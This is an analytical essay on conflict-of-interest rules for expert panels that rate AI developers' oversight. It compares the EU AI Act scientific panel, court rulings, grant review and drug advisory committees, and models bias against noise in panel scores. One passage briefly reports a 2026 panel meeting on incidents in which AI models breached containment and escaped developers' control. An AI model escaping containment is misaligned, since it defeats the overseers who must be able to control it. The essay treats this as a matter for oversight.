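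The EU excludes candidates automatically for two kinds of tie and decides the rest case by case, using a declaration form. Candidates answer questions about jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support over the past five years, and about patents, expert testimony and the interests of their spouses, children and parents. The European Commission tells them that answering "yes" does not automatically disqualify them. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of drafting or votes on some subjects.

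Candidates must declare shares in any one company if they are worth more than €10,000 or carry at least 5 per cent of the votes. Someone could therefore hold €9,900 in each of four developers, €39,600 in total, without declaring any of it. Candidates must also describe each tie, but the form has no column for the amount, so a reader may be unable to tell a travel grant from funding that covers half a laboratory's budget.

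The form is also unclear about evaluators' contracts. It asks whether the candidate's research organisation has received "support" from an interested company, and gives grants and sponsorships as examples. A candidate might reasonably regard a fee for testing a model as payment for work rather than support, and leave it out. The definition of close family omits siblings, although the form ends by asking about anything else that could undermine independence.

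### The dispute over the EU panel

Before the Commission wrote these rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked it to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. In the ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, but the ICCL said that managing them would be impossible in such an environment. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety, who held that conflicts must be eliminated.

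The ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, because the EU and its member states fund leading academics. If the Commission did run short, the ICCL suggested in its letter, it could place conflicted experts on the advisory forum, a separate body that includes industry. But the letter also quoted Jonathan Kanter, an American antitrust official, who said truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields. Both claims can be true if European AI researchers depend less on companies than the experts Kanter had in mind, but the letter gives no figures to show that they do.

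In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that experts' ties to industry need not be a problem if a decent number of panel members have none and the panel is "impartial as a group". He wanted people who had tested AI companies' leading models from the outside, and observed that the best experts often have contact with industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work.

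Zenner's standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose 12 of 60 members have ties to developers and lean half a point in their favor on a five-point scale, while the other 48 have no lean. The panel's average is then 0.1 points too favorable to developers. The 48 untied members reduce the error, but only members who lean the other way could cancel it. A host that recruited critics to do this would have to know how far each side leans.

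### The panel appointed in June 2026

The Commission named the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A spokesman for a Czech university with two members on the panel said that more than 1,000 people had applied (Metro.cz, *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*), which is about 17 for each seat. The ICCL was therefore right that a ban on current employees and contractors would leave enough people to fill a panel, although nobody has published how many of the applicants could assess a leading developer.

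Nationality limited the choice too. The regulation reserves four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and three associated countries, and sets a target of at least one member from each country. According to the published list, 49 of the 60 members hold one of these nationalities. Zenner doubted that every small country would have someone ready to advise on the most advanced models. If the panel lacks some kinds of knowledge, the ban on ties may be only part of the reason.

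According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Several members' careers show which links the ban permits. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for several developers. Hjalmar Wijk is chief scientist at METR (METR, *Hjalmar Wijk*), which depends on developers for access. Mantas Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, 2026), and the ban doesn't cover donations to a nonprofit like this one.

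These careers show that the EU has kept some experience of developers on its panel by excluding people for present ties but not past ones. None of the careers breaks the rule or shows which way a member would lean. V-Dem's wording would probably have excluded the former employees.

Members can also share an outlook without sharing a financial interest. Ten of the 60 belong to a single network of European AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). A register of company ties would not record this membership, which may not affect their advice. But if people in the network have similar views about which safety methods work, the panel contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

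The panel has another way to get the knowledge it loses by excluding insiders. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of the panel supports her. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or unsafe. Under the AI Act, a developer that doesn't comply with a request from the Commission, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

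In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and about what they had changed as a result.

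An index host can't compel anyone to answer, as the EU can, so it loses more knowledge when it excludes people. In the invented list of 200 candidates, barring only current staff halved the number with inside access, from 90 to 45. Even legal powers would not fully replace what these people know about the shutdown question, because developers can list past incidents when asked, but few would write down that their leaders would overrule the safety staff.

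### The legal cost of a conflicted expert

The ICCL warned that AI companies would challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It gave the example of D & A Pharma, a drug company that had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, in the EU. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed the application with outside experts, and the European Commission refused it. The company objected that some of the experts had worked for makers of rival products.

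A lower EU court dismissed the company's case in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) set that ruling aside in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* and annulled the refusal. It applied a test of objective impartiality, under which an agency must organise its work so that nobody has legitimate grounds to suspect bias. According to the court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), the EMA could not avoid this duty by requiring the company to prove that an expert was biased.

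An expert's roles can therefore disqualify her even if she has done nothing wrong. In this case, the roles included leading research, consulting and giving strategic advice for the drug industry. Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024) adds that the problem arises even when the conflicted person sits on an expert group that the agency's committee consults. This makes it risky for a public body to rely on Zenner's idea of a panel that is impartial as a group, because one member's conflict may be enough to overturn a decision.

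The ruling soon affected another medicine, the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. A group of neurologists had advised the EMA on it on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. The agency annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the approval process, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). An agency that discovers a conflict late may have to repeat work that was otherwise sound.

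A private index host doesn't owe developers the duties that EU law places on public agencies. But if the AI Office relied on an index to act against a developer, the developer might argue that a rater's ties had tainted the decision. A rule should also cover ties to a developer's rivals, because in the drug case D & A Pharma complained about experts who had worked for its competitors.

An index can recover from the late discovery of a conflict of interest more easily than the EMA could. Suppose five raters give a developer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, for an average of 2.2. If the host later finds that a rater who gave a 3 had an undeclared contract, it can remove her score and publish a new average of 2.0. This works only if the raters scored separately, because removing her score can't undo her influence on raters who discussed the company with her.

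### What grant review shows about knowledge and bias

While the Court of Justice considered whether an agency had guarded against the appearance of bias, Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examines whether decisions improve when experts close to the applicants' work stay away. It studies the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. Committees of scientists score the applications, and some members work on the same subjects as the applicants.

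A reviewer who praises an application from her own area may be favouring a colleague or recognising good work. To separate the two, Li used the fact that permanent committee members, who serve for several years, have more influence than temporary members, who fill in when needed. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier research.

Suppose two permanent panel members have cited Ana's work and two temporary members have cited Ben's. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that applicants like these, cited by the same total number of reviewers, were of statistically similar quality. If applicants like Ana still do better, it is probably because the reviewers close to them have more say.

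Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. She matched each of almost 100,000 applications to research that the applicant published on the same subject soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have paid for it, and counted that research's citations. This let her check whether committees judged quality more accurately when influential members knew the applicant's area.

Li found that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area but were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there. An early draft estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) still described the benefits of expertise as tending to dominate the costs of bias. The published version says that they "weakly dominate", which in economics means that the benefits are at least as large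 as the costs. The study therefore gives a host little reason to expect better ratings from excluding close experts, but the advantage of keeping them is small.

For oversight ratings, the answer also depends on how many raters the host averages. Suppose that a close expert leans half a point toward the developer and has a random error of 0.7 points, while a distant expert has no lean and a random error of 1 point. These numbers are invented. The expected squared error for *n* raters is then

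close experts: 0.25 + 0.49/*n*

distant experts: 1/*n*.

A single close expert has a lower error than a single distant one, 0.74 against 1. With five raters, the distant experts have the lower error, 0.20 against about 0.35, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. The two groups are level at about two raters. A host with plenty of capable distant experts can therefore exclude the close ones, even though it would prefer a close expert if it could ask only one person.

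That comparison assumes that outsiders make independent mistakes, but they often won't. If all five rely on the same flattering public report, they will all score the developer too high. A shared error of 0.4 points would raise their expected squared error from 0.20 to 0.36 and erase their advantage. METR's reviewers, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading material that the public had not seen. Excluding experts with ties removes the bias from those ties, but it can leave a panel whose scores are biased because everyone is missing the same facts.

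Li's result doesn't apply directly to shareholders or employees. The reviewers she classed as close to an applicant worked in the same research area, and the NIH already bars reviewers from applications in which they have a financial stake. Her study therefore supports keeping a researcher on the panel who knows a developer's monitoring methods well, but it offers much less evidence about whether to keep one who owns $2 million of the developer's shares.

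Bias can do slower harm that Li's estimate leaves out. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li asking whether a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into research or an application. In a piece for the American Economic Association, Li adds that people outside a clubby field may decide never to enter it. A small developer might likewise see little point in opening its records to a panel full of former employees of its largest rivals.

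### Exclusion as a way to remove critics

An exclusion rule can also be a way to remove particular experts. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who then led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years and that advisers should be independent of the agency. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received EPA money.

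Pruitt's argument had some force, because a scientist who depends on the EPA for her next grant might hesitate to criticise it. But the directive did not bar scientists who worked for or took money from the industries the EPA regulates. Though the rule sounded neutral, it mainly excluded university researchers, who were much more likely than industry scientists to have EPA grants.

Scientists and environmental groups sued. In February 2020 a federal court in New York struck down the ban because the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington ruled similarly in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. The agency had previously held that a grant alone did not create a disqualifying conflict, and the court faulted it for changing that position without acknowledging the change. The EPA abandoned the ban that summer. In March 2021 the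 agency's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed the members of two of the main science committees and began choosing replacements.

The courts objected that the agency had reversed its policy without explaining why, though they did not decide whether grant holders make biased advisers. A host can avoid part of this problem by writing its rule before it lists candidates, giving reasons for each tie it bars, and publishing how many people each clause excludes.

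It should also check which way the excluded people are likely to lean. Suppose that ten candidates are equally knowledgeable, and that five lean half a point toward developers and five lean half a point against them. Their errors cancel. A rule against developers' money removes three of the first group, leaving two who lean toward developers and five who lean against. The average lean becomes

(2 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ −0.21,

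so every developer scores about a fifth of a point too low. A rule that covered only campaigners' donations could tilt the panel the other way. A host that bars financial ties to developers should therefore apply the same threshold to money from their critics and to stakes in lawsuits against them.

### Cooling-off periods and divestment

A host can also ask candidates to end a tie instead of turning them away. A cooling-off period is a set wait after leaving a job or contract. The EU's AI regulation doesn't require one, but the delay between application and appointment had a similar effect. Applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026, so a member who left a developer just before the deadline had been gone for about eight and a half months when her term began.

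The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, introduced a two-year cooling-off period for its experts in 2017. Its current rules, *Competing Interest Management* (2025), provide for annual declarations and also oral ones, which can reveal ties formed since the last form. But two years is a long time in AI. If a former employee's knowledge of a developer's systems loses half its value each year, only a quarter is left after two years. In the invented list of candidates, inside access counts only if it dates from the past three years, so a three-year cooling-off period would exclude every candidate whose access came from a job at a developer.

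A waiting period helps only if an expert's tie to a developer weakens faster than their useful knowledge declines. Friendships, team loyalty and grievances may fade, but unsold shares remain a financial interest and can become more valuable during the wait. If a former engineer with $2 million in shares had to wait a year, the panel would lose half of what she knows without reducing her financial interest. The host would do better to ask her to sell the shares and admit her sooner.

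Selling the shares (divestment) removes this stake completely but can be expensive. If $1.6 million of the engineer's $2 million is taxable profit and the rate is 25 per cent, selling at once would bring forward a tax bill of $400,000, far more than the $7,200 that the panel pays her. She might also be unable to sell, because private companies often restrict the sale of their shares. People who already planned to sell could easily agree to divest, so a panel that requires divestment will recruit some former employees but probably not those with the most at stake.

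Suspending a role is easier for an expert than giving it up, but it leaves more of the tie in place. In June 2026 the Commission's new envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, agreed to suspend his seats on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that the Commission also arranged safeguards for the period after he leaves. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) describes how four campaign groups still asked the Commission to revoke his appointment, pointing out that he also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market. A rater on leave from a developer would raise the same difficulty, because she would know while scoring that developer that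 she was going back.

A cooling-off period after the panel's term more directly addresses raters' expectation of future work with a developer. The host could ask raters not to take a job or contract with any developer they have scored for 12 months after their last rating. This would weaken the incentive that led credit analysts to inflate ratings of their future employers. It would also deter younger researchers, because a year without access to the largest employers in their field could cost them far more than the panel pays. A host could deter fewer of them by applying the promise only to the three developers each rater covers, leaving her free to work for the other six.

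## Mixed panels, and a worked comparison of the three rules

An engineer who still works for a developer can't wait out a cooling-off period, and many former employees won't sell their shares to join a panel. A host that wants their expertise has to accept their ties and limit their role. Medical bodies have long dealt with similar conflicts of interest. The World Health Organization's cancer agency limits what experts with conflicts can do, committees that write treatment guidelines limit how many can serve, and the American drug regulator decides case by case whether each one may take part.

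### Restricting roles, numbers and individuals

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether chemicals, working conditions and other exposures can cause cancer. Companies sponsor many of the relevant studies, so some of the best-informed scientists have taken money from interested parties. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004), in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, describe the role that IARC, their employer, created for these scientists. An "invited specialist" reviews drafts, contributes her knowledge when the group discusses the evidence, and may help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance. She may not chair a meeting, write about the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation, whether by consensus or by vote. IARC publishes her name and her conflicts of interest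 in the finished volume.

A developer's current engineer could have the same role on an oversight panel. She could correct mistakes in the raters' file and explain who has permission to stop the company's coding agents, but she would not score the company or write the summary that raters use. Fact and judgment are harder to separate here than in cancer research. For example, if she says that alarms "usually" reach someone in time, she is describing the system but also coming close to scoring it.

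IARC applies a strict exclusion rule to everyone else in the group. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) reaffirmed that full members must have no conflicts and that only they may chair. It also told them to refrain from paid consulting and expert testimony on the topic until the volume appears. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, add that the agency considers public statements as well as money, and that someone unconnected with a study writes or checks its summary. An index host could likewise bar a rater who helped design a developer's safety test from summarising the results for the panel.

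The agency uses invited specialists sparingly. Two invited specialists and 21 members attended the 2018 meeting that revised these procedures. The working groups that reported in July 2024 and March 2026 had no invited specialists. IARC can manage without them because its members consider only publicly available research. An oversight panel would need them more often, since much of what raters want to know is unpublished.

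Guideline committees have found it harder to do without conflicted experts, because the specialists who treat a disease often advise the makers of its drugs. In an American diabetes guideline of March 2011, 19 of the 23 authors had relevant financial conflicts, and all four co-chairs had financial ties to industry, according to *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*. That year the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, issued standards for such panels. *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations Producing a Large Number of Clinical Practice Guidelines* explains that under these standards a panel should avoid conflicted members where it can, though it may need some. The standards limit them to a minority and require a chair without conflicts. Members should also sell relevant investments, leave companies' advisory boards, and explain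 to the group how their remaining ties could affect the recommendations.

A cap on the number of conflicted experts doesn't settle what those experts may do. The 2025 *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* lets experts with significant conflicts discuss the evidence but requires them to leave before the panel debates and votes on its recommendations. *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma* reports that the two coordinators of a German throat cancer guideline abstained on the only two parts affected by their conflicts. The panel behind *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* let everyone vote, but told members about each speaker's relevant conflicts so that they could allow for them. Journal reviewers who knew about authors' conflicts did not change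 their scores, so such a warning probably limits the influence of conflicts less than abstention does.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 committees of outside experts, who often vote on whether it should approve a product, though the agency makes the final decision. A member with a financial conflict cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver. It can do so only if the stake is too small to be likely to affect the member's work or the need for her expertise outweighs the conflict, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The FDA must publish the type and size of the stake, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

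In January 2025, for example, the FDA granted a waiver to let a member join a meeting about an injection for leg pain, although the member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. The FDA judged the member's expertise necessary and the stake small, at less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property. Such waivers are uncommon. Across 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, the FDA issued 496 invitations and one waiver, while members missed meetings because of conflicts 15 times. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012, but the FDA granted them to no more than about 4 per cent of participants in any year between 2015 and 2024.

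GAO criticised the FDA for not telling the public how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. The FDA withdrew its guidance on this in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. A host that decides case by case whether to admit experts with ties is open to the same complaint, especially from a developer that scores badly. It should therefore publish its admission tests before it applies them.

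### How tied members of drug committees vote

Drug committees hold recorded votes and declare their members' ties, so researchers can compare how members voted with the ties they had. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voting member or consultant declared a tie to an affected company. The researchers compared votes at 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no question about a product, and only some of these had both a divided vote and voters with ties.

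*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. This was enough data to separate members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's tie | Study | Voting for the sponsor's product, compared with members without such a tie |
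|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lurie and colleagues | 26 per cent less likely, but the plausible range runs from 61 per cent less to 39 per cent more |
| Competitor | Lurie and colleagues | 20 per cent more likely |
| Either | Lurie and colleagues | 10 per cent more likely |
| Sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds 1.49 times as high |
| Sponsor and competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds 1.16 times as high, which could be chance |
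| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board, with no such seat at a competitor | Pham-Kanter | Odds 4.97 times as high |

Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If 60 per cent of untied members would vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 69 per cent of people tied only to the sponsor would, and a ratio of 4.97 means that about 88 per cent of those on its advisory board would. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, warning that simply counting ties would lose good experts along with bad ones.

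The competitor result in the smaller study is odd, since we might expect someone who owns shares in a rival to oppose the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. They also had only 11 usable meetings at which someone was tied to the sponsor, far too few to find a modest effect. If AI experts resemble these committee members, a consultant to Google DeepMind might be too generous to OpenAI as well, even though that would go against her financial interest.

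The evidence from other studies is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that conflicted members had a weak tendency to vote for approval when conflicts were defined narrowly, as the FDA defines them, but a significant tendency to vote against it under a broader definition. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than conflicts did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviews 18 studies and calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

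None of these comparisons shows who was right. A cardiologist who sits on a sponsor's advisory board may favor its drug because she is paid, because she knows the trial data well, or because the company invited her after hearing that she liked it. The FDA had also excluded people with the most serious conflicts, so the figures cover only experts who passed its screen. An index host that admitted everyone might see a larger slant.

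A bias that would alter a published score can also leave a drug committee's decision unchanged. Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but the overall result never changed. A 9 to 4 vote, for example, is still a majority after three supporters are removed. An average of oversight scores would change every time, and the ranking could change too.

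Even a majority vote can depend on members with industry ties when opinion is evenly divided. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers with suspected heart risks, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, while the other members cast 56 per cent of theirs in favour. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

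### Influence in discussion

An expert who loses her vote can still persuade people who have one. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that "the main impact each member provides" is a contribution to the discussion. The paper also reports that at 38 per cent of meetings between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group partly funded by drug companies. One or two such representatives can rarely decide a vote by themselves, but they can speak for as long as anyone else.

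Suppose three tied raters on a panel of eight score a developer one point too high, and the five untied raters are right on average. The panel's average is 3/8, or 0.375 points, too high. Now let them talk first, and suppose each untied rater moves a fifth of the way towards the tied raters' view. The untied scores rise by 0.2 and the panel's average is too high by

(5 × 0.2 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 0.5.

The tied raters have three votes out of eight, but after the discussion they have as much weight as if they held half.

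There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. If tied members won over their colleagues, committees with more tied members should vote for drugs more often. Lurie and colleagues found no such pattern in the 76 meetings they studied, whether they counted ties to the sponsor, to competitors or to both. But the test was weak, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect and because the FDA may have needed more tied specialists for some kinds of drug than for others. The result gives some reason to doubt that tied members dominate meetings, but it can't rule out a shift as small as the one in the example.

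Members of the public who speak at the meetings show a much clearer slant. Across the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high among speakers with financial conflicts as among those without. Companies can pay supporters to travel to a hearing, so the difference probably reflects who comes to speak as well as how their opinions are affected by money. The review doesn't show that the testimony changed any votes.

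Some panels try to control discussion. In *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, the co-chairs enforced a rule of "no strong advocacy", under which members could state their views but not repeat them or press them forcefully. IARC is stricter with its observers, many of whom have company sponsors, and lets them speak only when the chair invites them.

Separate scoring before discussion gives better protection because it doesn't rely on the chair. Each rater reads the file, enters a score and a short reason, and only then hears from the others. This gives the host a set of scores that the discussion hasn't influenced. Separate scoring can't undo earlier influence, for example if all the raters have read the same tied expert's articles or know each other from conferences.

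Discussion is still worth keeping because it also corrects mistakes. For example, a rater may have missed the page that names the person who can order a shutdown. The host could let raters revise their scores after the discussion if they cite the fact that changed their mind, and keep both versions. If five raters without ties to developers all raise their scores after hearing from a developer's former employee and cite nothing new, the host has good grounds for using their original scores.

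### The three rules on one invented panel

Choosing between disclosure, exclusion and a mixed panel means trading bias against noise, as an invented example can show. A host wants to score one developer's oversight from 0 to 10, and five untied and ten tied experts are willing to take part. The untied raters have no shared bias, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The tied raters know the company better, so their random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, but they share a bias of *b* points in the developer's favour. All random errors are independent, and everyone scores before any discussion.

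The expected squared error is again the squared bias plus the variance. With *u* untied and *t* tied raters who count equally, the bias is *b* multiplied by the tied raters' share of the panel. For the variance, the host adds up the individual variances (1.5² = 2.25 and 0.9² = 0.81) and divides by the square of the number of raters:

error = (*tb* / (*u* + *t*))² + (2.25*u* + 0.81*t*) / (*u* + *t*)².

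**Exclusion.** Only the five untied raters take part, so there is no bias and the error is

(5 × 2.25) / 5² = 0.45.

**Disclosure only.** All 15 take part. The tied raters make up two-thirds of the panel, so its bias is 2*b*/3 and the error is

(2*b*/3)² + (5 × 2.25 + 10 × 0.81) / 15² = 0.444*b*² + 0.086.

**Capped mixed panel.** The host admits three of the ten tied raters, which keeps them in a minority, as on a guideline panel. The bias is 3*b*/8 and the error is

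(3*b*/8)² + (5 × 2.25 + 3 × 0.81) / 8² = 0.141*b*² + 0.214.

| Shared bias *b* of tied raters | Exclusion | Disclosure only | Capped mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.86 | 0.78 |

Setting the formulas equal in pairs gives the points where the best rule changes. Disclosure only and the mixed panel have the same error when 0.304*b*² = 0.128, or *b* ≈ 0.65. The mixed panel and exclusion have the same error when 0.141*b*² = 0.236, or *b* ≈ 1.30. Disclosure only is therefore best for a bias below 0.65, the mixed panel between 0.65 and 1.30, and exclusion above 1.30.

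Nobody knows what *b* is for AI oversight. The drug committee studies don't provide an estimate, because yes-or-no votes don't translate into points on a scale and nobody knows how the members should have voted. *b* could even be negative if most of the insiders who volunteer are disappointed former staff, but the formulas would be the same because they depend only on *b*². The host can learn something about the bias from the scores it collects, but it has to choose a rule before collecting them.

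The comparison depends on small differences. A bias of 0.65 is 6.5 per cent of the scale, which is less than most people could detect in their own judgment. On these figures, the mixed panel is the safer choice for a host that can't say whether *b* is nearer to 0.5 or 1.5, because its error is only 0.05 above the best rule's at 0.5 and 0.08 above at 1.5. The error for disclosure only is 0.64 above the best rule's at 1.5.

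### Changing the assumptions

The example favors untied raters by assuming that they share no bias. They might all be too harsh if the host recruits them from among people who worry about AI, or too lenient if they all rely on a developer's flattering public report. The panel's bias is then the average of the tied and untied groups' biases, weighted by the number of raters in each.

Suppose the untied raters are half a point too harsh and the tied raters one point too generous. The mixed panel's bias is (−5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 8, or about 0.06, and its error is 0.22. Exclusion now has an error of 0.45 + 0.5² = 0.70. The two groups' biases nearly cancel, and the mixed panel remains better than exclusion until *b* reaches about 2.7. If the untied raters are half a point too generous instead, the biases add up, and exclusion becomes the best rule once *b* reaches about 1.03. So a host that doesn't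 know the direction of its untied raters' bias can't be sure whether tied raters will offset that bias or add to it.

| Assumption | Disclosure only is best | Mixed panel is best | Exclusion is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | *b* below 0.65 | 0.65 to 1.30 | above 1.30 |
| Untied raters are 0.5 too harsh | below 0.79 | 0.79 to 2.69 | above 2.69 |
| Untied raters are 0.5 too lenient | below 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.03 | above 1.03 |
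| Tied raters are no more precise (1.5) | below 0.66 | 0.66 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| Only the gap between two developers matters, and tied raters favour one of them | below 0.92 | 0.92 to 1.83 | above 1.83 |
| Only the gap matters, and tied raters favour both equally | always | never | never |

Most of the benefit of admitting tied raters comes from having more raters, rather than from insiders' better knowledge. If tied raters are as imprecise as everyone else, the mixed panel's error becomes 0.281 + 0.141*b*², and exclusion becomes the better rule once *b* exceeds 1.10 instead of 1.30. The case for a mixed panel therefore depends heavily on a shortage of untied raters. A host that could fill all eight seats with untied raters would have an error of 2.25/8 = 0.28, which beats the mixed panel with better-informed insiders once *b* exceeds 0.69. With 15 untied raters the error would be 0.15,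 and the eight-person mixed panel would never be better. Li's study of grant review is consistent with this, since it found only a slight net benefit from close experts.

The model probably makes large panels look better than they are, though, because it treats the tied raters' random errors as independent. Ten people who worked on the same safety team may all have seen the same delayed launch and missed the same quiet exception. The tenth person's score then adds much less information than the formula implies.

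If raters are equally lenient toward every developer, and each developer's panel has the same mix of raters, their leniency distorts the scores but not the ranking. Noise is then the only problem for readers who just want the ranking. The squared error of the gap between two developers' scores is twice the variance of one score. This error is 0.90 under exclusion, 0.43 for the mixed panel and 0.17 for disclosure only, so the largest panel has the smallest error, however biased it is.

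That result depends on the tied raters being equally lenient towards both developers. General sympathy with the industry might produce equal leniency, but shares in one company would not. If the tied raters favour only one developer, all their bias stays in the gap between the two scores. The second developer's score still adds noise, so larger panels keep some of their advantage and both thresholds rise by a factor of √2.

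### Averaging the groups separately

With a simple average, the score depends on the makeup of the panel. Suppose five untied raters give a developer 4 on average and tied raters give it 6. With three tied raters, the average is 4.75. If all ten tied experts accept the following year, it rises to 5.33, even though neither the company nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. The host can prevent this by averaging each group separately and then combining the two averages with fixed weights. With equal weights, the score is 5 in both years.

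In the original example, the untied group's average has a variance of 2.25/5 = 0.45, and the average of all ten tied raters has a variance of 0.81/10 = 0.081. If the tied group gets a weight *w*, the error is

(1 − *w*)² × 0.45 + *w*² × (0.081 + *b*²).

Equal weights give 0.133 + 0.25*b*², which is better than all three original rules when *b* is between about 0.49 and 0.86. A weight of 3/8, the tied raters' share of the mixed panel, gives 0.187 + 0.141*b*². This weighting has the same bias as the mixed panel but less noise, because the host hears from ten tied raters instead of three.

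The improvement is hardly worth paying for. At the earlier rate of $800 a day, with three days per developer, seven more raters would cost $16,800 per developer and reduce the squared error by less than 0.03. But if all ten have already submitted scores, the host does better to use them all at a limited weight than to pick three.

The best weight depends on the bias. Minimising the formula gives

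*w* = 0.45 / (0.531 + *b*²),

which is about 29 per cent when *b* is 1 and 10 per cent when it is 2. The weight never reaches zero, so a host that knew the size of the bias would always give tied raters some say. In accuracy alone, excluding them makes sense only because the host doesn't know *b* and might give them too much weight. It may have other reasons to exclude them, such as the legal rules that bind a public body.

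Publishing the two averages side by side also shows readers a disagreement that a single number would hide. A 4 from outsiders and a 6 from insiders could mean that insiders are biased or that outsiders have missed something, and a reader can ask the host which it is. Three raters with ties to developers just meet the minimum suggested earlier for publishing a category's scores without exposing anyone.

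### Informants without a score

A host can also follow IARC and take facts from tied experts but no scores. Their bias then no longer enters the formula's average directly. It can still affect the average through the untied raters who listen to them, but those raters should also become more accurate because they know more.

Suppose what the informants say reduces each untied rater's random error from 1.5 to 1.2 points, and each rater also absorbs a fifth of the informants' bias. With five raters the error is

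1.2²/5 + (0.2*b*)² = 0.288 + 0.04*b*².

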